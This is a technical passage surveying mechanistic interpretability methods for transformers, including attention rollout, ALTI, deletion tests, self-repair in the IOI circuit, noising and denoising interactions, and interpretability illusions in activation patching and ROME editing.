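Suppose a network reads "red blue second" and must name the colour at the given position. At the last position, a head attends to "blue" and copies it. ALTI will correctly give "blue" a high score. But changing "second" to "first" would make the head attend to "red", so the output depends just as much on the instruction. Any score that "second" gets reflects how much of its own vector remains at the last position, not its effect on where the head attends.

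A token can also get a low score when the output depends on it. Suppose another network outputs "yes" if the word "red" appears anywhere, and its heads attend only to that word. On the input "blue green", the heads give almost no weight to either colour and attend to a sink token instead. Rollout and ALTI will give "blue" a low score, yet replacing it with "red" would change the answer. In a decoder, only the causal mask guarantees that a position cannot depend on a token, and the mask rules out only later tokens.

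The vector-based methods all have this gap, because they hold the attention weights at their values from a single run. Gradient-weighted attention narrows it only slightly. The gradient of an attention weight measures how the output would respond to a change in that weight, but doesn't identify which token would have to change to cause it. The gap also matters in real circuits. In the IOI task, the repeated name affects the output mainly by reducing the name mover heads' attention to "John".

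### Tests against other methods

The usual test for a ranking of tokens is to delete the top ones and see how far the model's confidence in its answer falls. Ferrando and colleagues did this with BERT, deleting up to half of each text. The table gives the average fall in probability, so higher is better. The first three datasets contain reviews, and the fourth tests verb agreement:

| Method | SST-2 | Yelp | IMDB | Verb agreement |
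|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.118 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.111 | 0.214 | 0.315 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.255 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

(A later comparison in the same paper gives ALTI 0.221 on Yelp, still the highest score.) Much of ALTI's lead comes from taking direction into account. When Ferrando and colleagues used vector lengths instead, with squared distances in both versions, the score on SST-2 fell from 0.300 to 0.134. ALTI's rankings were also more consistent than those of gradient methods across ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights.

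In the experiments by Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, the differences were smaller. On SST-2, rollout scored 0.322, the method of Chefer and colleagues 0.399 and integrated gradients 0.401. They deleted up to 90% of the tokens, which removes the important words under almost any ranking. They also tried deleting the lowest-ranked tokens first, which should have little effect on the predicted probability. On IMDB, the average fall in probability was 0.123 for rollout, 0.045 for the method of Chefer and colleagues and 0.014 for the version of maximum flow that multiplies attention by gradients.

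Recent tests on images mostly agree that plain rollout does poorly. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) removed the 196 patches of each image one at a time, once from the least important and once from the most important. The score is the difference in average confidence between the two orders:

| Images | Rollout | Layer-wise relevance propagation | AGCAM | BiCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.269 | 0.340 | 0.369 | 0.382 |
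| VOC, two classes | 0.148 | 0.403 | 0.427 | 0.463 |
| COCO, two classes | 0.181 | 0.398 | 0.414 | 0.441 |

BiCAM is the paper's own method. *GLIMPSE* (2025) found that rollout did even worse than raw attention in a model that answers questions about images. When the top 30% of image patches were deleted, rollout scored 0.901 and raw attention 0.723, where lower is better.

Adding gradients improves attention-based explanations, but does not always make them better than other methods. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) tested explanations of a model that reads breast MRI scans. Rollout with gradients for the chosen class did better than a version that ignored the class. It and Grad-CAM were the two best methods on deletion. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025), Grad-CAM beat gradient-weighted rollout for all four transformers, on both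 blood cell images and breast ultrasound.

### What a deletion test measures

These scores depend on what replaces the deleted part. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared nine replacements, using 6,000 explanations of a vision transformer. The ranking of explanation methods changed so much with the replacement that the paper calls deletion unreliable, both for this model and for a convolutional network. The opposite test, which starts from an empty image and restores the highest-ranked parts first, was somewhat more stable.

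Jia and colleagues offer a likely reason for the reversal in their results. Rollout scored 0.221 when they set the top-ranked pixels of a wafer map to zero and 0.693 when they blurred them, where lower is better. Blurring fills a pixel using the values of its neighbours. If rollout has marked a small, compact defect, the neighbours may still contain enough of it for the model to recognise, so a more accurate attribution map could get a worse score.

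*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* blocks attention to the deleted patches instead of filling them in, which it describes as the most principled option. Blocking a token also shifts the attention it would have received to the other tokens. In our toy network, blocking the empty token raises the output from 1 to 10, even though that token has no content to remove.

Deletion also produces inputs unlike those seen in training, so the model's confidence may fall because the input is unfamiliar. Ferrando and colleagues cite evidence that such tests favour methods that also alter the input. RISE, which covers random parts of an image, fits this pattern on the wafer maps, where it beat every method that reads the network's internals. But on photographs of manufactured objects, Jia and colleagues found that RISE did worse than Grad-CAM for all three models on which they used Grad-CAM.

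On those photographs, rollout had the worst deletion score of the four standard pairings of model and method, at 0.770. But its map overlapped most with the actual defects, scoring 0.244 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the others scored 0.102 to 0.141. We can't tell from these two scores alone whether the model relied on something other than the defects or the deletion test misjudged the map.

The more basic problem is that a ranking of inputs does not show the route information took through the network. In *GLIMPSE*, maps of human attention to the same images scored 0.589 on deletion, better than both rollout and raw attention. These maps contain no information about the model. They do well because people and the model often need the same parts of the picture. A good deletion score is therefore evidence that a method finds useful inputs, but not that information travelled along the paths the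 method shows.

### From a trace to an intervention

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) is the most direct attempt to map such paths. The method works backwards from the model's prediction, measuring how much each head, MLP and residual connection contributes to the vector it feeds, using a measure of closeness similar to ALTI's. It keeps only the connections above a threshold. Because it needs a single run and no corrupted input, researchers can apply it to any text, even one with no sensible corrupted version. It shows what makes up each vector, but not whether the answer would change if a contribution were removed.

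Attention-based tracing can show which positions exchange information and how a model's use of its context varies with position, and it can help researchers choose which heads and tokens to test first. It is most useful where that is enough, or where patching everything would take too much compute. In the study by Jia and colleagues, RISE needed 4,000 runs for each image, and rollout needed one. ALTI or a gradient-weighted method is a better choice for these uses than plain rollout.

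A researcher has to change a token to show that the answer depends on it, and patch or block a route to show that the answer depends on that route. In the colour example, ALTI would point to "blue". Patching the value vector at that position with one from "green" would change the answer to "green", which would confirm that the head copies its answer from there. Patching the head's query with one from a prompt that ends in "first" would change the answer to "red", which would show that the instruction helps determine where the head attends.

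## Does a component's measured effect belong to that component alone?

When patching a head changes the answer, the size of the change depends on both the head and how the rest of the network responds, because everything after the head recomputes. Many circuit searches nevertheless treat the change as the head's own contribution, scoring components one at a time and keeping the highest scorers. In the toy network, noising one head had no effect because the other head still supplied the answer, and trained networks also compensate, though less neatly.

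### Later parts make up for the loss

Wang and colleagues discovered this while checking the IOI circuit. The three name movers write the correct name to the output, so disabling all three should have ruined the model's answers, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated path patching on the damaged model, found other heads writing the name instead, and labelled the eight strongest "backup name movers". Only four of the eight closely resemble the regular name movers. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

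Dropout can't be the general explanation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without it. They measured each layer's importance in two ways on 1,209 factual prompts. One was the layer's direct contribution, the part of the top answer's logit that comes straight from the layer's output. The other was the fall in that logit when they ablated the layer, here by replacing its output with the output from another prompt. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less than the direct contribution, although ablation should lower it by at least that much, since it can also disrupt later layers.

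Ablating an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The ablated layer's direct contribution predicted the compensation best at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance in compensation. Almost all the compensation at that layer came from the MLPs.

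The MLPs' response is not really a repair, because they don't take over the head's function. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3, which was the head's net effect. Ablation understates what a head was doing only when another component takes over its function.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads on ordinary text and checked whether the model compensated. They define self-repair as the change in the right answer's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If ablating a head removes a direct contribution of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair for many late heads in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token.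 On some tokens, ablating a helpful head even raised the right answer's logit.

Some of this repair comes from the final normalization rather than from later heads or MLPs. Before the unembedding, the model divides the final vector by a number proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually shortens the vector, so the division shrinks the other components' contributions less. Suppose the right answer's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and ablating it makes the remaining contributions 2% larger after the division. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this effect offsets about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average.

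They argue that circuit searches can still work when repair is imperfect, because the searches only need to identify which components matter. A few components matter so much more than the rest that losing part of a score rarely changes the result. This argument is weaker for borderline components, or for a task like IOI, where the compensation was nearly complete.

### Overdetermination and preemption

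In Mueller's example of overdetermination, Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a bottle at the same moment. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) notes that the term normally refers to causes that are not necessary for their effects. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if Suzy had missed. Mueller classes backup heads as preemption because they take over only when the regular heads fail. Ablation can find the regular heads if the backups only partly compensate for their loss. To find the backups, a researcher has to ablate the regular heads first.

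Rushing and Nanda suggest that preemption could arise if several heads can do the same job. The earliest head would do it and leave a signal that the job is done. As evidence, they found that the backup name movers started moving names when given the residual stream that the regular name movers read. The backup heads also move names in some ordinary text, so they are not only backups.

Whether two components look redundant can depend on the data. In an example from Mueller, one neuron detects geography terms, another detects political terms, and both help predict country names. The two neurons may have nearly the same effect on a narrow set of texts, but their effects would differ more on a more varied set.

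Denoising is better at finding components that can replace each other, as in the toy network's OR gate. Heimersheim and Nanda contrast this with an AND gate, whose components need each other, as when a later head depends on an earlier one. Noising finds these components more easily. Real components rarely fit either pattern exactly, so it helps to measure how much the noising and denoising results differ.

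### Where the disagreement comes from

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this disagreement the interaction:

$$\text{noising effect} = \text{denoising effect} + \text{interaction}$$

They write it as NIE = PIE + INT, using "natural indirect effect" (NIE) for the noising effect. In the earlier four-run example, the denoising effect was 2 and the noising effect was 1, so the interaction was −1. The equation is true by definition, so their contribution is to explain where the interaction comes from and when it disappears.

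A component adds its output to the residual stream, which also carries information around it. For an attention head, this bypass includes the vector that entered the layer and the outputs of the layer's other heads. Let $m$ and $m'$ be the component's clean and corrupted outputs, and let $r$ and $r'$ be the clean and corrupted values of the bypass. Later layers receive only the sum of the two. If $\Psi$ stands for all the later computation, up to the logit difference, then

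$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{noising effect} &= \Psi(r+m) - \Psi(r+m')\\
\text{denoising effect} &= \Psi(r'+m) - \Psi(r'+m')
\end{aligned}
$$

Both lines make the same change to the component, but the first makes it beside a clean bypass and the second beside a corrupted one. Suppose $\Psi$ is affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant, $\Psi(z) = w\cdot z + c$. Then $r$ and $r'$ cancel, both effects equal $w\cdot(m-m')$, and the interaction is zero however different the inputs are. With a curved function they no longer cancel. For single numbers and $\Psi(z) = z^2$, the interaction is

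$$2\,(m-m')(r-r')$$

The general formula has the same form:

$$\text{interaction} = (m-m')^\top \bar H\,(r-r')$$

where $\bar H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, averaged over the region between the four runs. The interaction is therefore small if the component barely changes between the two inputs, if the bypass barely changes, or if the later computation is nearly affine in that region. A transformer's later layers are not affine in general, because they contain softmaxes, MLPs and normalisation steps.

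Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe the denoising effect as the effect that flows only through the component. This is true in that the bypass keeps its corrupted value, but the size of the effect still depends on that value. If we swapped the labels "clean" and "corrupted", the old noising effect, with its sign reversed, would become the new denoising effect. Neither measure belongs to the component alone unless the interaction is zero.

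### Two rankings of the same heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, using corrupted prompts with three unrelated names. The table shows a selection, with ranks running from the most helpful head to the most harmful:

| Head | Group | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect | Denoising rank | Noising rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
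| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |

Head 9.6 even appears to help in one direction and hurt in the other. Inserting its clean output into a corrupted run raises the logit difference, but replacing that output in a clean run also raises it.

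The S-inhibition heads have the opposite problem. They steer the name movers away from the repeated name, which matters only if the correct name is there to copy. The corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so restoring S-inhibition head 8.6 has almost no effect on the logit difference between the two names. Keeping only the top 26 heads ranked by denoising would drop eight of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads. Ranking by noising keeps all nine, but the four backup heads that resemble name movers fall from ranks 4–12 under denoising to ranks 15–128.

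The rankings disagree more for some tasks and models than for others. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the two effects was 0.996 on subject-verb agreement, where one word changes between singular and plural. On IOI, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 with three unrelated names. It was 0.15 in GPT-2 medium on IOI with unrelated names, and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on continuing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15".

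This helps to explain why Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects of attention heads nearly added up to the total effect. The exact sum is

$$\text{total effect} = \text{direct effect} + \text{denoising effect} + \text{interaction}$$

and their indirect effect is the denoising effect if we call the edited sentence the clean one. The edit changed only "she" to "he", so the heads and their bypasses probably changed little, which keeps the interaction small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.603 on a gender-bias task from the same study, however, so a small edit doesn't guarantee that the rankings agree.

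Vig and colleagues also found that the effects of individual heads nearly added up to their joint effect, which a small interaction between each head and its bypass can't explain by itself. Suppose head A feeds head B, B feeds the output, and everything is linear. Patching A, patching B, and patching both all give the same effect, so the individual effects sum to twice the joint effect, even though neither head interacts with its bypass. For the individual effects to nearly sum to the joint effect, the important heads must also have acted mostly in parallel.

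Choosing very similar prompts can shrink the interaction, but it also changes which heads researchers can find. On indirect object identification (IOI) with swapped names, the noising and denoising rankings nearly match, and none of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26 under noising. With three unrelated names, noising ranks induction head 5.5 second. Swapping the names keeps a repeated name in the prompt, so the outputs of heads that detect repetition change less.

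### Ablating whole groups

Interactions between components cause further surprises when researchers ablate several at once. For two components or groups A and B,

$$\text{joint noising effect} = \text{effect of A} + \text{effect of B} + \text{cross-interaction}$$

The cross-interaction between two components is positive if removing either one increases the other's effect, as with backups, and negative if removing either one reduces it, as with heads in a chain.

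Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered it by 4.75. Ablating every head did less damage than ablating the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

This is less strange given that the original logit difference averages about 3.6 on this task. A fall of 3.68 leaves the logits of the two names almost equal, as we would expect when every head's output comes from a prompt with different names. A fall of 4.75 leaves the wrong name with the higher logit, so the 118 heads outside the circuit must be shifting the difference toward that name.

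Ablating the heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has already been ablated. Ablating the circuit alone lowers it by 4.75. The interaction between the two groups is −2.52, so ablating both lowers the logit difference by 4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52, apart from rounding. The usual test of a circuit ablates everything outside it while leaving the circuit intact, so it measures only the outside heads' effect when the circuit is working.

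Group ablations also complicate the account of backup heads. If a head takes over from the name movers, its noising effect should grow once they are ablated. Head 10.2's effect rose as expected, from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2's switched from −0.36 to 0.24. But for three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers, the effect changed by at most 0.02.

The effect of negative name mover 10.7 changed much more, from −1.25 to 0.27. Cross-interaction is symmetric, so ablating this head first would increase the name movers' joint effect by the same amount, 1.52. Much of the apparent backup may therefore come from a negative head that stops suppressing the answer, much like the late MLPs in Chinchilla.

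MLPs can overlap too, as attention heads do. In GPT-2 small's circuit for completing a range of years, ablating the second MLP lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating the third lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is more than the sum of the two separate effects. Earlier work had described the early MLPs mainly as a chain, but in a pure chain the joint effect should have been smaller than that sum.

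### What researchers can do about it

The least compute-intensive response is to report both noising and denoising effects, which takes one extra patched run per component. Mueller recommends keeping a component if removing it weakens the behaviour or if inserting its active value produces the behaviour. This identifies the components of simple AND and OR gates, but it can still miss redundant parts. Suppose three heads each output $x$, and an MLP returns the majority value. Noising one head leaves two correct votes, and denoising one head supplies only one. Both effects are therefore zero for every head, and so is the interaction.

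Patching two of the three heads together would reveal them, but there are quickly too many groups to test. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ possible groups. A greedy search, which adds one head at a time, needs far fewer tests, but its first step would find nothing in the majority example. The search that exposed gaps in the IOI circuit was also greedy, but Wang and colleagues found the resulting sets hard to interpret because they mixed heads from several groups. Grouping heads by function works better if the researcher already knows their functions.

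Measuring effects only at the output can also hide steps in a mechanism. In Mueller's example, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a neuron can affect a head, and that head can affect the answer, even if changing the neuron doesn't change the answer. Mueller measured effects on an intermediate feature of a small Pythia model instead of on the model's output. The feature helps continue numbered lists, and the search found earlier features for numbers and number lists that the original circuit had left out.

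Shapley values can also be used to average a component's effect over contexts. The components are the players, and a group's payoff is the output when its members have clean values and the others have corrupted ones. In the majority example, each head gets one third. Unlike the payoffs under which attention flows are Shapley values, this one requires a new run of the network for each group.

When two components carry the whole effect, each one's Shapley value is the mean of its noising and denoising effects. In the toy network, this is 0.5 for each head, whether the MLP returns the larger, the smaller or the average of the two outputs. The Shapley value divides credit fairly, but it doesn't distinguish heads that can replace each other from heads that only work together.

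Exact Shapley values also take $2^n$ runs for $n$ components, which is manageable when $n$ is small. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides a head's importance among its query, key and value, which takes only eight combinations. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) scores all 704 heads of TinyLlama, so it has to use a pairwise approximation, which can miss effects that appear only among three or more heads.

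Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, give each component three scores instead of one. They measure how much restoring a component improves the prediction for every possible set of other components already restored. The component's uniqueness is the smallest of these gains. Its redundancy is the gain when nothing else has been restored minus the smallest gain, and its synergy is the largest gain minus the gain when nothing else has been restored. In the toy network, each head has a redundancy of 1 and a synergy of 0 if the MLP returns the larger head output, and a redundancy of 0 and a synergy of 1 if it returns the smaller.

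The method was tested on all 1,024 combinations of ten IOI heads, and it separated redundant backup heads from synergistic pairs. It gave head 9.6 a negative uniqueness because the head makes the prediction worse in its least favourable context, which fits its negative noising effect. With more components, researchers have to sample the contexts and may miss the worst one, so the estimated uniqueness can be too high. Three numbers can also be too few to describe a head's role. In the majority example, each head would have a synergy of 1 and a redundancy of 0, although the network can lose any one head without harm.

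Vaidyanathan and colleagues prefer to treat the interaction itself as evidence about what a component does. In the IOI circuit, the interaction was negative for the name movers and the four backup heads that resemble them. It was positive for the heads that supply them with information about the repeated name, but also for the negative name movers, which have a quite different role. Only cross-interactions with the S-inhibition heads separated these two positive groups. The cross-interactions were negative for all 36 pairs with the heads that supply information and positive for all 8 pairs with the negative name movers.

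These patterns were easy to recognise because Wang and colleagues had already worked out the heads' roles by hand. In a less familiar circuit, a large interaction is a good reason to test a component together with others, but it does not show which ones.

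## Do interventions show what the network does, or what it can be made to do?

A patch combines values from two runs, so it can create a state that no input produces, as it did when we patched one head of the two-head toy network. The patch may then change the output through parts of the network that do nothing in ordinary use. How much this distorts the result depends on whether the researcher inserts noise, a zero, an average, a whole state from another prompt or a single learned direction.

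### Noise, zeros, averages and other prompts

Suppose an attention head outputs 6 when the subject is singular and 5 when it is plural. Replacing its output with 0 removes the information about grammatical number, but it also removes the baseline of 5 that later layers receive in both cases, and the model may fail for that reason alone. The average, 5.5, is close to the usual values, but the head never outputs it. If the original subject is singular, only the 5 from a matching plural sentence is a real output that changes nothing except grammatical number. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite work by Miller and colleagues showing that a circuit's score changes with the choice of replacement.

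The results also depend on how researchers corrupt the input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise, as in causal tracing, with swapping key words for similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". On 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the effect of MLPs around layer 16, much as Meng and colleagues had reported. With swapped words, the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, swapping words gave sharper results than noise.

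Part of the peak also came from patching several neighbouring MLPs at once, as Meng and colleagues had done. With noise, patching three, five or ten layers together gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects.

Experiments on the IOI task suggest how noise affects the model internally. On clean prompts, the name movers gave the correct name, "Mary", an average attention weight of 0.58. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the name movers shifted their attention to "John", which was now the correct answer. When they added noise to that word instead, the heads split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference after a replacement, but only about half of it after noise. Noise also made a duplicate-token head look harmful, although Wang and colleagues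 had found that this head helps.

For these reasons, Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words where possible. The result still depends on which words are replaced. Replacing the second "John" revealed at most one of the three name movers, while changing the two names in the first clause revealed all three with almost every technique they tried. A drastic replacement can also hide components if the researcher measures probability. When the names were replaced with three unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer was only 0.0005, so the negative name movers could barely lower it further. Measuring the logit difference still revealed them.

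Ordinary patching can't be used with some realistic corruptions. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studies how models recover from damaged prompts, including prompts with missing words or added distractions. Its patching experiments cover only replaced and misspelled words, because the other changes alter the number of tokens, so positions in the damaged prompt no longer match those in the original.

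### A silent unit that carries the effect

Even two ordinary prompts can produce an unfamiliar state if the researcher patches only part of it. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that copies a number $x$. It has three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The third unit carries $x$ to the output. The first unit also contains $x$, but nothing reads it. The second would affect the output, but it is always 0. Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in values from a run on 5:

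| What we patch | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction $h_1 + h_2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, we patch along the unit vector $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt 2$, which adds

$$\big(v\cdot h_{\text{source}} - v\cdot h_{\text{base}}\big)\,v = (2,\ 2,\ 0)$$

The two runs differ along $v$ only because $h_1$ differs, but the patch spreads this difference over both $h_1$ and $h_2$, which activates $h_2$. The output then changes exactly as it does when we patch $h_3$, so a method such as DAS, which searches for directions by their effect on the output, scores $v$ and $h_3$ equally.

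MLPs allow many such combinations. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but outputs a vector of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity cannot affect the output. Makelov and colleagues test a direction by removing the part that the output matrix maps to zero, then patching along the rest. If the effect mostly disappears, it depended on differences that the output matrix normally discards.

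They found a real case in the IOI task. They used DAS on the layer 8 MLP, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, to learn one direction for the order of the two names. They then patched between sentences that differed only in this order, to try to make GPT-2 small prefer the wrong name. A 100% drop in the logit difference leaves the two names level on average.

| What they patched | Drop in logit difference | Answers switched |
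|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the MLP direction removed almost half of the logit difference, while patching the whole MLP slightly increased it. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so finding such a direction provides little evidence about what the MLP has learned.

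Makelov and colleagues present the residual-stream direction as a success. It kept most of its effect after they removed the part that the name movers' queries ignore. Its cosine similarity with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The S-inhibition heads also write to it. These results connect the direction to the components before and after it, which a change in the output alone would not show. They therefore recommend searching in the residual stream and checking more than the final answer. They expect misleading directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components.

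### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They reproduced the main IOI results, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP.

Their central argument is that the test also rejects good explanations. In the toy network, the output ignores any change that raises $h_3$ by 2 and lowers $h_2$ by 1. The $h_3$ direction therefore has an ignored part too:

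$$(0, 0, 1) = (0, -0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)$$

When they patch along the second vector alone, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. So $h_3$ would fail the test, even though Makelov and colleagues had presented it as the true carrier.

The calculation leaves the second vector at its reduced length, although the original code rescales such vectors to length 1. In this network, rescaling closes the gap and gives an output of 5, whereas Wu and colleagues say that it makes the gap larger. However, the rescaled test also gives 5 for $h_1 + h_2$, so it no longer detects the illusion. Each version of the test therefore gives the wrong result for one of the two directions.

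Their more general point does not depend on this calculation. Real inputs move the hidden state along (1, 0, 1), while the output reads the direction (0, 2, 1). Nothing makes the two line up, so a direction that carries information will usually include a part that later layers ignore. What counts as a silent unit also depends on the choice of axes. If we describe the first two units by their sum and difference, the same network computes

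$$y = x - x + x$$

and the $h_1 + h_2$ direction carries a real copy of $x$, which another copy cancels. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network. In a transformer, they argue, a similar change of axes would mix components with different functions, and strong signals are unlikely to cancel almost exactly in layer after layer.

Wu and colleagues also regard an IIA of 4% as a failure to find any structure, since their own studies often reach far higher values. They point out that the logit difference can fall by half without changing the answer, for example when the probability of the preferred name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But the average logit difference in the IOI task is about 3.5, so a drop of 46.7% removes about 1.6. Makelov and colleagues note that three components with effects of that size could reverse the answer.

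A second experiment by Makelov and colleagues is more open to criticism. They trained a separate direction for each pair of facts to change GPT-2 XL's factual answers, such as from "Paris" to "Rome". Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to reproduce one known answer and would probably fail on other facts. This objection does not apply to the IOI directions, because they were tested on sentences with new names and templates.

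The two groups largely agree on what the patches do. The −8% for the whole MLP and the result with random weights are strong evidence that GPT-2 small does not use this MLP to pass on the order of the names. The patch supports only the weaker claim that the MLP contains a direction that can influence the answer.

### Finding a fact and editing it

A similar problem arises when researchers edit a model permanently. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to decide where to apply ROME, which replaces a fact by changing the output matrix of one MLP. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing was a good guide. For 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with how well an edit at that layer produced a new answer.

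The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success. Adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. That is probably not the only reason tracing explained so little. They also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact. Across these experiments, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was clearest when the edit had to produce the right answer from the same noisy input that tracing uses, a task with little practical value.

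Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. ROME adds a matrix $ab^\top$ to the MLP's output matrix $W$. For neuron activity $u$, the edit and a patch along a unit direction $v$ change the MLP's output by

$$\text{edit: } (b\cdot u)\,a \qquad\qquad \text{patch: } (v\cdot u_{\text{source}} - v\cdot u)\,Wv$$

ROME's edit and the patch both add a fixed vector, scaled by a projection of the neurons' activity. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a slightly more flexible version of the patch closely approximated ROME's edits. Removing the part of its direction that $W$ maps to zero left this patch with almost no effect. An edit can therefore work through a dormant pathway in a layer that has no role in recalling the fact.

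A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that a layer stores the fact. But as Hase and colleagues say, the poor correlation is not evidence that tracing is wrong about where a run carries information. They suggest that many layers could store a fact, though only some do. They also credit tracing with identifying the subject's last token as important, and ROME works better there than at other tokens. Zhang and Nanda's finding that tracing is sensitive to noise is a more direct reason to doubt the layers it picks out.

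### Which unusual states matter

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, consider when an unusual state undermines a conclusion. They first show that such states are hard to avoid. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. With enough swaps, this happens for any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. They also measured shifts away from natural states in trained models for three common methods, including Boundless DAS.

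Many of these shifts are harmless to claims about the output, since adding a vector $v$ to the state does not affect the output if later layers do not use it. But $v$ may still change the activity of neurons along the way, so a researcher who makes a claim about those neurons has to account for it.

Harmful shifts activate pathways that are silent on natural states. In an example by Grant and colleagues, a state with four entries feeds three units:

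$$
\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \operatorname{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)\\
u_2 &= \operatorname{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5)\\
u_3 &= \operatorname{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)
\end{aligned}
$$

The network answers A if any unit is active and B otherwise. The natural states for A are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates $u_1$, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates $u_2$. The natural states for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate no unit.

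A common way to turn B into A is to add the difference between the two class averages, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B state then becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the answer changes to A. But the only active unit is $u_3$, which no natural state activates, so the change doesn't show how the network normally recognises A.

The side effects can also stay hidden until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third answer, C, which depends on an outside signal. On natural states, a signal below 1 never produces C, but after the patch any signal above 0.75 does. A researcher who tested the patch only with weaker signals would miss this side effect.

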